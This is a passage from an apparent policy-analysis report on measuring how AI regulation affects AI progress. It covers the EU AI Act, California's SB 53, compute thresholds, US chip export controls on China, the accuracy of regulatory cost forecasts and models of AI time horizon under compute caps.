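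The GDPR studies can't test this directly, because the law and the confusion about its meaning arrived together. Comparing the EU with the UK comes closer. The UK kept broadly the same data protection law after leaving the EU, yet had fewer late and missing models. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Only the slower clarification fits the argument about uncertainty, but the two places also differ in enforcement. Companies may also care more about launching early in Britain because their English-language products need less adaptation.

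Even if uncertainty about the rules causes most of the harm, an estimate of a law's effects should include that harm when the law's vagueness is what makes companies hesitate. The role of uncertainty matters more for choosing a remedy, since clearer guidance might remove much of the harm without weakening the protection.

Some of the uncertainty around American state AI laws comes from the federal order to challenge them in court, which Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen warn may itself deter innovation. If investment in AI companies fell after SB 53, a researcher would have to ask whether investors were reacting to the law or to doubt about whether it would survive.

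### Why frontier rules leave few comparisons

Rules for frontier models apply to a handful of developers, and most of these developers come under the same rules on the same day. In the formula that Kreitmeir and Raschky used, Dᵢₜ would be 0 for all of them before that day and 1 for all of them after it. The term λₜ, which captures anything that affected everyone at once, would then include the effect of the law, and no amount of data on these developers could separate that effect from the others.

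Comparing places with and without such laws doesn't solve the problem either, because developers sell the same models in both. The AI Act can also cover models that a company uses only internally, as Andrš (2026) explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, so withholding a model from sale may not exempt it. Synthetic control would also work poorly for California, which is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, because no weighted average of other states would match its record in AI.

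Chinese developers are the obvious comparison group, but American restrictions on chip exports have affected them over the same period. Competition could also distort the estimate by changing how the comparison group behaves. If a law slowed OpenAI and Anthropic, their rivals might feel less pressure to hurry, or might speed up to take the lead.

A researcher could still compare developers by how much a law requires them to change. Of the seven companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2025, three already reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. If SB 53 works, the other four should have improved their testing more than those three since it took effect. There are 35 ways to divide seven companies into groups of four and three. If the real division produced the largest gap, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 3 percent, which is low for such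 a small sample. A harder problem is that companies with weak testing might have caught up without a law, because their customers demanded it or because they copied their competitors. A researcher would need several years of data from before the law to see whether they were already catching up.

Researchers can also compare models within one company. SB 53 requires transparency reports for frontier models, so a researcher could examine whether a developer's documentation improved more for those models than for its smaller ones. But a company that hires a testing team to comply with the law may well use it on all its models. The smaller models would then improve too, and the estimate of the law's effect would be too low.

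Access is easier to study than development, because release dates can differ between places. Extending GovAI's data past August 2026 would show whether late and missing releases in the EU became more common once the Commission could enforce the AI Act. The UK has no such law, so it could serve as the comparison, at least for companies that don't treat Europe as a single market.

### Comparing developers near a legal threshold

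When a law applies only above a certain size, the cases just below the line can show what would have happened to those just above it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design:

effect at the threshold = average outcome just above it − average outcome just below it

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. The American state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ and apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If developers tested models just above 10²⁵ operations for an average of 40 days and models just below it for 30, the law probably caused the 10-day difference, because the two groups of models should be almost identical in other respects.

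This reasoning fails if developers choose which side of the 10²⁶ threshold to be on. A developer that planned to train with 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations could avoid the threshold by using 2 percent fewer, and lose very little capability. The developers with the weakest testing might be the most willing to do this. They would then be concentrated just below the threshold, and comparing the two sides would make the law look more effective than it was.

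Researchers look for developers shrinking their models to avoid a law by checking whether more models than expected fall just below its size threshold. Suppose that, from the overall pattern of model sizes, they expect 10 models in a narrow band below the threshold and 9 in a similar band above it, but find 15 and 4. Then about five developers have probably shrunk their models. This effect would be worth reporting in its own right, as a small loss of progress and a larger gap in the law's coverage.

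The data are too thin to show whether models gather just below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's list had only three models above that threshold in May 2026, and outsiders' estimates of training compute are rough. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations might appear anywhere between 4.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁶, which would hide any gathering. Growth in training compute also leaves few models near the threshold. A developer whose largest training runs grow fivefold each year would go from 20 percent below it to 20 percent above it in about three months.

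The European threshold is more promising because more models have passed it, and developers have to notify the Commission when they do. With access to those notifications, the AI Office could run the comparison far better than an outside researcher. But the frontier has moved well beyond 10²⁵ operations, so the estimate would mostly describe smaller or less advanced developers. Even if accurate for them, it could be a poor guide to how the Act affects OpenAI or Google.

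The $500 million revenue threshold is harder to manipulate. A company is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework, since the lost sales would usually be worth far more than the paperwork costs. But a valid comparison would need several frontier developers with revenue near the threshold, say $400 million to $600 million a year, and a company that can afford to train frontier models rarely stays in that range for long.

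## Chip export controls on China as a test case

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines that make them. These controls are the most direct attempt yet to slow AI development by limiting computing power. They have been in place for four years, and researchers have studied their effects on trade, company finances, chipmaking and AI models.

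The controls are a security measure. Their goal, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), is to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. They don't require anyone to test a model or report an incident, as a safety rule might. Slower AI development in China is therefore a success for the controls, though it would be a drawback of a safety rule.

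"Export controls" can mean several policies. Since 2018 the United States has pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that American firms can't supply without a licence. Rules issued in 2022 covered whole categories of chips and equipment, and officials tightened them in November 2023. In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened them by approving sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Each study below evaluates a different part of these controls.

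### Effects on companies and trade

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used difference-in-differences to compare 149 Chinese firms on the Entity List with unlisted Chinese firms between 2012 and 2024. The comparison firms came from a pool of 115,333, with more weight given to those that had resembled the listed firms. On average, listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and staff by 33 percent over the following five years. It had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a firm can meet its debts.

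The solvency result is weaker than it sounds, because the sample includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing. A firm that went bankrupt in the first year would be left out. The same requirement excludes the 491 Chinese firms added to the list in 2023 and 2024, when the contest over AI was most intense.

The revenue result could overstate the damage to China. A listed firm might move its business to a new company that is not on the list, and the data can't show how often this happened. Customers might also switch to an unlisted Chinese rival. As with the factories that moved between counties, the revenue gap between listed and unlisted firms would then grow by more than China lost overall.

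Neither result provides much evidence about AI. The list includes companies that built up islands in the South China Sea, whose sales have nothing to do with language models. Even for a technology company, lower revenue need not mean less innovation. A study by Liu and others, which Albertson and colleagues cite, found that Chinese firms exposed to a 2007 American rule on exports with military uses raised their research spending by about 50 percent and obtained more patents.

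*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines the controls on products. It uses monthly data on exports of 32 types of semiconductor product from the United States and six other economies, from January 2017 to August 2024. For each controlled product, it compares the change in exports to China with the change in exports of the same product to other countries, and with the change in exports of uncontrolled semiconductor products to China. The second comparison helps to remove the effect of anything that affected all of China's semiconductor trade, such as a recession.

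American chip exports to China fell by 22 percent in the study's preferred estimate, which is only weakly significant, and by 36 percent in an estimate that counts only continuing trade. American exports of chipmaking equipment did not change significantly, but the other economies' equipment exports to China rose by 66 percent, with the largest rise, 139 percent, from the EU. A stricter estimate, which allows for changes in Chinese demand for broad groups of products, reduces the 66 percent to about 37 percent.

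Some of this increase was probably stockpiling. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, and Chinese firms had reason to buy before they took effect. Beijing was also paying for new factories at the time, which would have raised demand for equipment even without controls. For both reasons, the figure is a poor guide to how much foreign suppliers would sell China in a normal year.

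Export values are an even poorer guide to computing power. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US limits, and it has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power. China could therefore have spent as much on Nvidia chips as before and received much less computing power. Trade data also combine AI chips with ordinary ones, and record a chip smuggled through another country as an export to that country. Bonnet and colleagues found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production, but their figures combine advanced chips with older types used in cars and appliances.

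### China's chip industry without the controls

Trade data can't show what China would have built with equipment it never received. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), an essay by Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, tries to reconstruct this. In 2019 China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was about to receive its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, a type made only by the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government blocked the sale, and SMIC never got one.

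Miller argues that without the export controls, SMIC would have bought many more chipmaking machines and the Chinese government would have increased its funding. SMIC would then have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind Taiwan's TSMC. Western chipmakers would have invested less because they expected Chinese competition to reduce their profits. China's main memory-chip company would also have made better fast memory for AI processors.

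China has remained a minor producer of AI chips. The American commerce secretary estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of them, would make only 200,000 in 2025. In 2024, China legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips.

The first step of Miller's reconstruction is the most secure, because the sale was going ahead until the Dutch government stopped it. The rest is a judgement about how companies and governments would have behaved. Miller expects that SMIC would have overtaken Intel, which also has EUV machines, so the machines alone can't explain SMIC's projected lead. Much of that lead would have to come from Chinese subsidies.

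Critics of the controls say that without them, Chinese companies would have gone on buying foreign chips, as they had for decades while Beijing urged them to buy local ones. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) warns that cutting off American chips will push China to develop its own more effectively. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* offers the most evidence. Chinese equipment makers held 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. The market research firm TrendForce expects domestic companies to supply half of China's AI chips in 2026.

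But the domestic share can rise even when domestic production does not. If China makes one million AI chips and imports three million, its domestic share is 25 percent. If a ban then cuts imports to one million, the share rises to 50 percent, although Chinese factories make no more chips than before. The domestic share of chipmaking equipment could have risen in a similar way if Chinese firms bought fewer foreign machines in 2025 after stockpiling them.

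Beijing had also been trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It has spent an estimated $150 billion of public money on the industry since 2014 and aimed to make 70 percent of the country's chips at home by the end of 2025, but it reached about 30 percent. The controls probably made Chinese buyers more willing to accept local products, but nobody has measured how much of the growth would have happened anyway. The CSIS analysis itself accepts that the equipment controls have, at least in the short run, kept China from making chips more advanced than 7 nanometres, a generation that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

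Even a strong boost to Huawei would not yet have made up for the lost imports. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis considers what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. These would contain about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia makes that year. On aggressive assumptions, Huawei's entire output would equal 4 or 5 percent of Nvidia's. So even if Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls, China would have had roughly twice as much computing power from the H200s as from Huawei. The comparison leaves out Huawei's smaller domestic rivals, and it would be less favourable to the controls if Chinese production grew faster than its author, who supports the controls, expects.

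Controls on chipmaking equipment can hurt Chinese chipmakers by making production harder, while controls on chips can help them by removing foreign competitors. For this reason, the think tank ITIF (2025) supports equipment controls but opposes broad bans on chips. An estimate of the combined effect of equipment and chip controls would not show the effect of each.

Critics also argue that the shortage has taught Chinese developers to build good models with less computing power, and they usually cite DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used for o1, the first model trained to reason at length. But the figure for o1 is speculative, and DeepSeek already knew that the approach worked.

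DeepSeek has invented useful techniques for saving computing power. But to attribute these techniques to the controls, a researcher would need to show that Chinese companies became more efficient than they would have been with more chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in efficiency from either DeepSeek or Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The critics' other claim, about domestic chipmaking, has much better support.

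### The gap between Chinese and American models

The most direct measure of Chinese AI is how long its models take to match American ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023 on its Capabilities Index. Most other trackers compare open-weight models with closed ones. Anyone can download open-weight models, and the best of them are Chinese. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares the two on 17 benchmarks, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

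| Measure | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, Chinese models | 2023–2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Private benchmarks, open-weight models | 2026 | 8–10 |
| Public benchmarks, open-weight models | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, best open-weight model | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Mozilla report, Chinese open-weight models | September 2026 | 4 |

The lag is about twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. A single release can also change the lag by months. On the Artificial Analysis index, it peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released its V3 model. In the study of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest only a month later, when DeepSeek released R1.

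Whichever estimate of the lag is right, the effect of the controls also depends on how far behind Chinese models would have been without them. Suppose the current lag is four months. If Chinese developers would have trailed by four months anyway, the controls have had no effect on the lag. If they would have caught up, the effect is four months, and if they would have led by two months, it is six.

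Analysts disagree widely about how far China would lag the United States in AI without the controls. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, which implies little or no lag. Epoch AI is less convinced, because the developers with the most computing power have produced many of the biggest inventions, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for prices. Epoch AI's record of the gap can't settle the disagreement because it starts in 2023, after the main controls began, so unlike the record of steamboat explosions, it has no earlier trend to extend.

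Chinese developers have also had several ways around the controls, and each may have made the lag shorter than it would be under perfect controls.

#### Stockpiled and smuggled chips

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made nearly three million chip components for Huawei, which obtained them illegally through a shell company. Some of the AI chips that Huawei sold in 2025 probably contain these components, so some apparent Chinese output may come from a stockpile made in Taiwan. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cites a *New York Times* report on a market in Shenzhen where vendors described sales of hundreds or thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. Nobody has a reliable total. A researcher who counted only legal imports would conclude that Chinese developers needed far less computing power than they used.

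#### Rented computing power

Chinese companies have been able to train models on chips without importing them. Epoch AI lists cloud rental, alongside smuggling, as a way for Chinese developers to get more computing power. Rented chips would not appear in China's trade figures.

#### Copying from American models

Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1.

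Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI tentatively thinks that distillation offsets much of a tenfold difference, but not all of it. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so today's lag could be a bad predictor of who would be ahead. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore separates China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States.

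#### Differences in investment

American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. Some of that difference would exist without the controls, because the American companies are richer and have more customers abroad. But some may be an effect of the controls, since a Chinese company that can't buy the best chips has less reason to build a data centre. Adjusting for the whole difference would therefore hide part of the effect, as with SB 53 and chip purchases.

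A short lag could therefore mean that computing power matters less than American officials believed and the controls achieved little, or that the controls held China back a great deal but copying and smuggling hid the damage. Miller concludes that the controls have not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. This fits the benchmark scores he had in mid-2025, but those scores don't rule out that Chinese models would have been ahead without the controls. Even if the controls did little to slow model improvements, they may have limited how many users Chinese companies can serve. After releasing R1, DeepSeek had to restrict access for paying developers, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve them.

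The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when copying becomes harder. In November 2026, Ahmed reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of the controls and an American crackdown on distillation. If the gap widens, that will suggest China depended on American chips and models, but it won't show how much China depended on each, because both became harder to get at about the same time.

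### Implications for a safety rule that limits computing power

If the American government capped the computing power its companies could use to train a model, so that safety research had time to catch up, the effect on the frontier could be much larger than anything seen in China. Chinese developers stayed within months of the leaders with a tenth of the computing power, but they were followers and could learn from OpenAI and Anthropic. Leading companies bound by a cap would have nobody ahead of them to copy.

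Officials could probably find violations of a training cap more easily than smuggled chips, because the cap would apply to a few companies with enormous data centres, while smugglers move chips across borders in small boxes. But a national cap might send training abroad, much as controls on American equipment coincided with a surge in sales from Europe and Japan. An evaluator who measured only American training runs would then overstate how much the cap slowed progress worldwide, and could miss an increase in risk if the work moved to a country with weaker rules.

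As with SB 53, the evaluator would have to start the evaluation period when companies first expected the cap, since they could buy chips early or start their largest training runs before it took effect. Progress in the first year might then look normal, so the evaluation would need to cover several years.

The studies of China also suggest measuring each step between the rule and its intended result: the chips that companies own or rent, the size of their training runs, the ability of their models and the number of people who use them. Researchers have had to guess at most of these for China. A government planning a cap could require its own developers to report their chips and the size of their training runs, starting several years before the cap applied.

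## Official cost estimates and how they compare with actual costs

Governments usually estimate the effects of a proposed rule in a regulatory impact assessment, an official forecast of its costs and benefits. American agencies have had to prepare one for every major rule since the Reagan administration, and the European Commission prepared one for the AI Act. Researchers have compared several dozen older forecasts with the rules' actual costs.

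### How an assessment works

Suppose a government proposes requiring outside experts to test every new AI model. Officials start with the baseline. If 20 of 50 developers already hire outside testers, the rule changes what the other 30 do. Officials then estimate the cost per firm, often by listing the required tasks and multiplying the hours they take by a wage. At €200,000 a year for each of the 30 firms, the rule costs €6 million a year.

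Suppose officials believe that the 30 firms' models would do €80 million of damage a year and that testing would prevent a tenth of it, a benefit of €8 million. If that damage would have happened five years after the testing, they discount the benefit, reducing its value by a fixed percentage for each year. At 7 percent, the default rate in *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), a report by the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), €8 million in five years is worth €5.7 million today, and the rule fails the cost-benefit test. At 3 percent it is worth €6.9 million, and the rule passes.

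Now suppose that 35 developers were already hiring testers, not 20. The rule then affects 15 firms, so it costs half as much as forecast and prevents half as much damage. Officials estimated the cost per firm correctly but set the baseline too low. A critic who looked only at total spending would say they had made the burden look twice as large as it was.

### What rules turned out to cost

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared the forecast and actual costs of 28 rules, mostly from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. They counted a forecast as accurate if it was within about 25 percent of the later figure. Forecasts of total cost were usually too high. The two agencies' forecasts of unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton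 of pollution, were often accurate, and the errors were as likely to be too low as too high. The totals were too high mainly because officials overestimated how much the rules would change, so they probably overestimated the benefits too.

OMB compared forecasts with results for 47 rules and had cost figures for 40. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) collected newer studies that included costs for eight federal rules.

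| Review | Rules with cost figures | Forecast too high | Accurate | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 11, accurate or unclear | 3 |
| OMB, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Morgenstern, 2018 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

These samples are small, and researchers chose rules that had usable data. OMB's sample includes nine rules from the earlier study, and five of Morgenstern's six overestimates were energy standards for household appliances. OMB also found that agencies had overestimated the benefits of 19 rules and underestimated those of only two. Anyone who cites inflated cost forecasts as a reason to regulate more should therefore also expect smaller benefits than agencies forecast.

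Official estimates can be far too low. An EPA rule required fuel companies to use more biofuel, and the price of the credits they used to comply reached 15 times the agency's cost forecast in 2013 and again in 2014. Speculation explains part of that price, but the EPA had also failed to allow for delays in developing advanced biofuels. Regulators could underestimate the cost of an AI rule in the same way if it depended on a safety technique nobody had perfected.

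Even the "actual" costs are estimates. Harrington and colleagues judged that the EPA had overestimated the cost of the second phase of its acid rain programme. Morgenstern, using a later study, classed the EPA's figure for the same phase as an underestimate, because almost a quarter of the generating units in that study had not chosen the cheapest way to comply.

Simpson (2011) argues in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that frequent overestimates don't prove bias. Suppose a rule has an 80 percent chance of costing €80 million and a 20 percent chance of costing €180 million. The best forecast is the average, €100 million, which will be too high four times out of five. The 18 forecasts that Simpson, an EPA economist, could compare with actual costs were consistent with being right on average. With so few comparisons, he could easily have missed a moderate bias. His more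 useful conclusion is that individual forecasts were often far off, so a legislator shouldn't simply scale them all down.

### Why the forecasts miss

Regulated firms often find cheaper methods than officials expect. An earlier version of the Harrington study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), gives several cases. Analysts of the acid rain programme thought older boilers could burn a mixture with at most 5 percent low-sulphur coal, but some plants managed 40 percent. Officials also expected a limit on a toxic chemical in beef to force farmers to destroy 17,000 cattle, but the farmers changed their practices and destroyed three.

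Incomplete compliance also makes a rule look less expensive than it is. After OSHA limited emissions from coke ovens in 1976, the industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because plants did not fully comply. But each unit of reduction cost more than OSHA had expected.

Agencies also get much of their data from the industries they regulate. Simpson describes a study by Hart Hodges of 12 rules for which industry had forecast the costs. All 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure. Companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate, but some may simply quote the price of existing equipment, because it isn't worth designing something better for a rule that may never pass. Companies also complain when an agency's estimate is too low, but nobody has the same reason to complain when it is too high.

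Forecasts can also be too low, because assessments usually leave out the investment that a rule discourages and the innovation that it slows, such as the drugs that Peltzman believed the 1962 amendments had prevented. Harrington and colleagues cite models of the whole economy in which the long-run cost of regulation is 30 to 50 percent higher than direct spending on compliance. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine 2025), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes lost investment and innovation central to its case against state AI laws. An assessment that correctly predicted developers' paperwork costs under such a law could still leave out the costs that opponents care about most.

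### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter proposed that well-designed environmental rules prompt innovation that offsets some or all of the cost of complying. If this held for AI, a safety rule might not slow progress at all.

After OSHA limited exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, a manufacturer brought a better production process to market within a year. The direct costs of the rule were 20 to 25 percent of the forecast. Simpson also cites a congressional review of eight OSHA rules, which suggested that two industries may have saved money by complying.

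But a rule can cost less than expected without paying for itself, and a new technology that appears after a rule may have had other causes. Textile mills met OSHA's cotton dust limits cheaply partly because foreign competition had pushed them to modernise, and the new machines produced less dust. Many economists doubt that firms would leave large savings untouched until a regulator forced them to act. Porter's supporters reply that managers overlook savings until a rule makes them examine how they work.

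A more direct test is how much a firm's total costs rise when it reports spending another dollar on pollution control. If innovation fully offset the spending, total costs would stay the same or fall. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of 11 industries that found an increase of about 80 cents, so savings elsewhere covered about a fifth of the spending. They also cite a study of steelmakers that found increases as high as $12, which suggests large hidden costs. This evidence supports a partial offset in some industries, but it would be unwise to assume that savings will cover the full cost of an AI safety rule.

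### The disputed cost of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and hired researchers to estimate its cost. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) based its estimate on an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. It listed the tasks that five requirements would create, such as keeping records and arranging human oversight, and used the German statistical office's standard tables to estimate the time each would take. The estimated cost of compliance was €29,277, or 17 percent of the development cost.

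Renda and colleagues then subtracted 36 percent for work that companies would do anyway by 2025, and assumed that only 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk and subject to the requirements. This gave an estimated cost to the EU economy of €347 million to €726 million in 2025. The 36 percent came from assumptions, not from a survey of what companies did. They assumed that IT firms could already avoid half of the cost, and that sectors that used less data could avoid less but would catch up over time.

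*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, July 2021) estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank where Mueller worked, gave a figure of €10.9 billion a year by 2025, 15 times the upper estimate in the Commission's study. The Center is affiliated with ITIF, and The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with 'warnings'* (2021) drew attention to its links with large technology companies.

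Both sides were using the same study, which the think tank CEPS had led. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had apparently applied the 17 percent to all AI investment, without allowing for low-risk systems or for work that companies would do anyway. The arithmetic supports this, since the €726 million figure becomes about €11.4 billion without those two adjustments, which is close to Mueller's figure.

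Mueller told the press that the central question in the debate was how many systems the Act would treat as high-risk, according to *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), an article on ITIF's website. His report classed sectors making up 35 percent of the economy by value as high-risk. CEPS answered that the Act covers particular uses within a sector, such as software that grades students, and not everything a school does with AI. Even if 35 percent of systems were high-risk, the study's upper estimate would rise only to about €2.5 billion a year.

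Mueller also warned that a small business could pay €400,000 for one high-risk product, or 40 percent of its annual profit. CEPS traced the €400,000 to the upper estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, plus €71,400 for a year's maintenance. A company that already has such a system would avoid most of the cost, and one that had to set it up would spend about 7 percent of the same profit in each later year. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, nevertheless repeated the 40 percent figure.

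The €31 billion figure is a poor reading of the study, but the study's own total understates the Act's full potential cost because it leaves out legal advice and consultants. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* adds that the total counts only compliance costs, and so misses effects such as higher prices and market uncertainty.

In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, the trade body DIGITALEUROPE put the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year. The article does not explain the calculation. The figure matches the 2021 study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, so it may be more than four times the study's estimate for Europe.

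Nobody can yet check these totals against actual spending on high-risk systems, because the forecasts were for 2025 and the EU has postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027. The 2021 proposal also contained no duties for general-purpose models, so neither side in the dispute estimated the cost of the rules that now apply to companies like OpenAI.

Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for ITIF, argues that most of the burden falls on American firms, whose chatbots account for more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic, and emphasises fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover. For Microsoft, 7 percent of its fiscal 2025 revenue of $281.7 billion would be $19.7 billion, more than the $13 billion a year it expected from AI. But the 7 percent maximum applies to prohibited uses such as social scoring, and the maximum for general-purpose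 models is 3 percent. A company that obeys the law pays no fine, so a cost estimate would have to multiply any fine by the chance of receiving one.

### Safety testing and automated compliance

Estimates for frontier models often express the cost of safety rules as a share of the cost of training. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated that the safety testing in proposed American rules would add about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, so he raised the total to 1 percent. On his blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan accepted 1 to 2 percent as a reasonable estimate of extra spending but objected that rules also limit how fast a whole organisation can work. Alexander replied that his tenfold increase already covered this.

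Comparing official cost estimates with actual costs requires data on delays. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and testing costs 1 percent of that, or $10 million. If testing delays the release by two weeks and the model would have earned $200 million a month, the company receives about $100 million later than planned. It loses less than that if customers keep paying for its older model, but the delay could still cost more than the tests.

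Alexander's figure is based on conversations. Checking it would require developers' financial accounts, and even those might not be enough. When the EPA (2014) tried to measure the cost of its own rules in four case studies, it struggled to separate spending on required pollution controls from other investments made at the same time. AI developers' spending on compliance is similarly hard to separate, because one round of testing can serve a regulator, a customer and the company's own engineers.

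O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI itself to make much compliance work cheap. Future systems could run the tests, write the transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. They therefore suggest "automatability triggers", under which a law would take effect only once automation had cut compliance costs below a set level. This would also help small companies, which find such costs harder to bear. Their example of high compliance costs is also a forecast, California's estimate that its 2018 privacy law would initially cost about $55 billion.

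Their argument fits the record of firms finding cheaper ways to comply than regulators foresaw, but it is a forecast, and they accept that some costs will remain. An AI system might write a safety report in minutes, but the company would still lose sales if the report led it to hold back the model. A trigger would also leave the public without the law's protection until compliance became cheap.

Someone would also have to measure compliance costs to know when the trigger had been met. Developers know the most about these costs, but those that oppose the law could delay it by reporting high figures, much as industry overstated the cost of all 12 rules that Hodges checked. A regulator could instead pay an independent laboratory to do the required work on a sample model each year, and publish the cost.

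## Models of AI progress under slower or capped computing power

No government has yet capped the computing power its own AI developers can use, so nobody can study the effects of such a cap. The American export controls come closest, but they restrict Chinese companies that can learn from the leading developers. A researcher can instead write equations for how AI capability depends on computing power and research, estimate the coefficients from past data, and then slow the growth of computing power in the model as a cap would. Hornbeck and Rotemberg used a similar method when they removed railroads from their model of the American economy.

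### From computing power to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this kind for METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. It begins with:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, and A measures how good the algorithms are. If A doubles, a training run of a given size produces a model as capable as a run twice as large would have produced before. Developers improve their algorithms by running experiments, which the model describes with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

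yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments take a constant share of a developer's compute. Combining these pieces gives:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

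Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 percent more training compute with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, the time horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. At OpenAI, the two grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

The model implies that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months, and a rule stretches this to 14. After 42 months, the time horizon would have doubled six times without the rule, to 64 times its starting length, but only three times with it, to 8 times. The rule therefore leaves the time horizon at one eighth of what it would have been. Without the rule, the time horizon would have reached 8 times its starting length at month 21, so the rule has caused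 a delay of 21 months.

If the growth rate halves for 42 months, the delay is 21 months, whether the time horizon had been doubling every 7 months or every 4. For an evaluator, the share of growth a rule removes therefore matters more than how fast growth was.

The same equation suggests that a rule that only uses up some compute would delay AI progress only slightly. If mandatory tests took 1 percent of a developer's compute every year and the rest grew as before, the time horizon would be about 0.9 percent shorter. At a 7-month doubling time, that is a delay of about three days. A law like SB 53 could still slow AI progress by making a company wait for test results, but the compute it used would have little effect.

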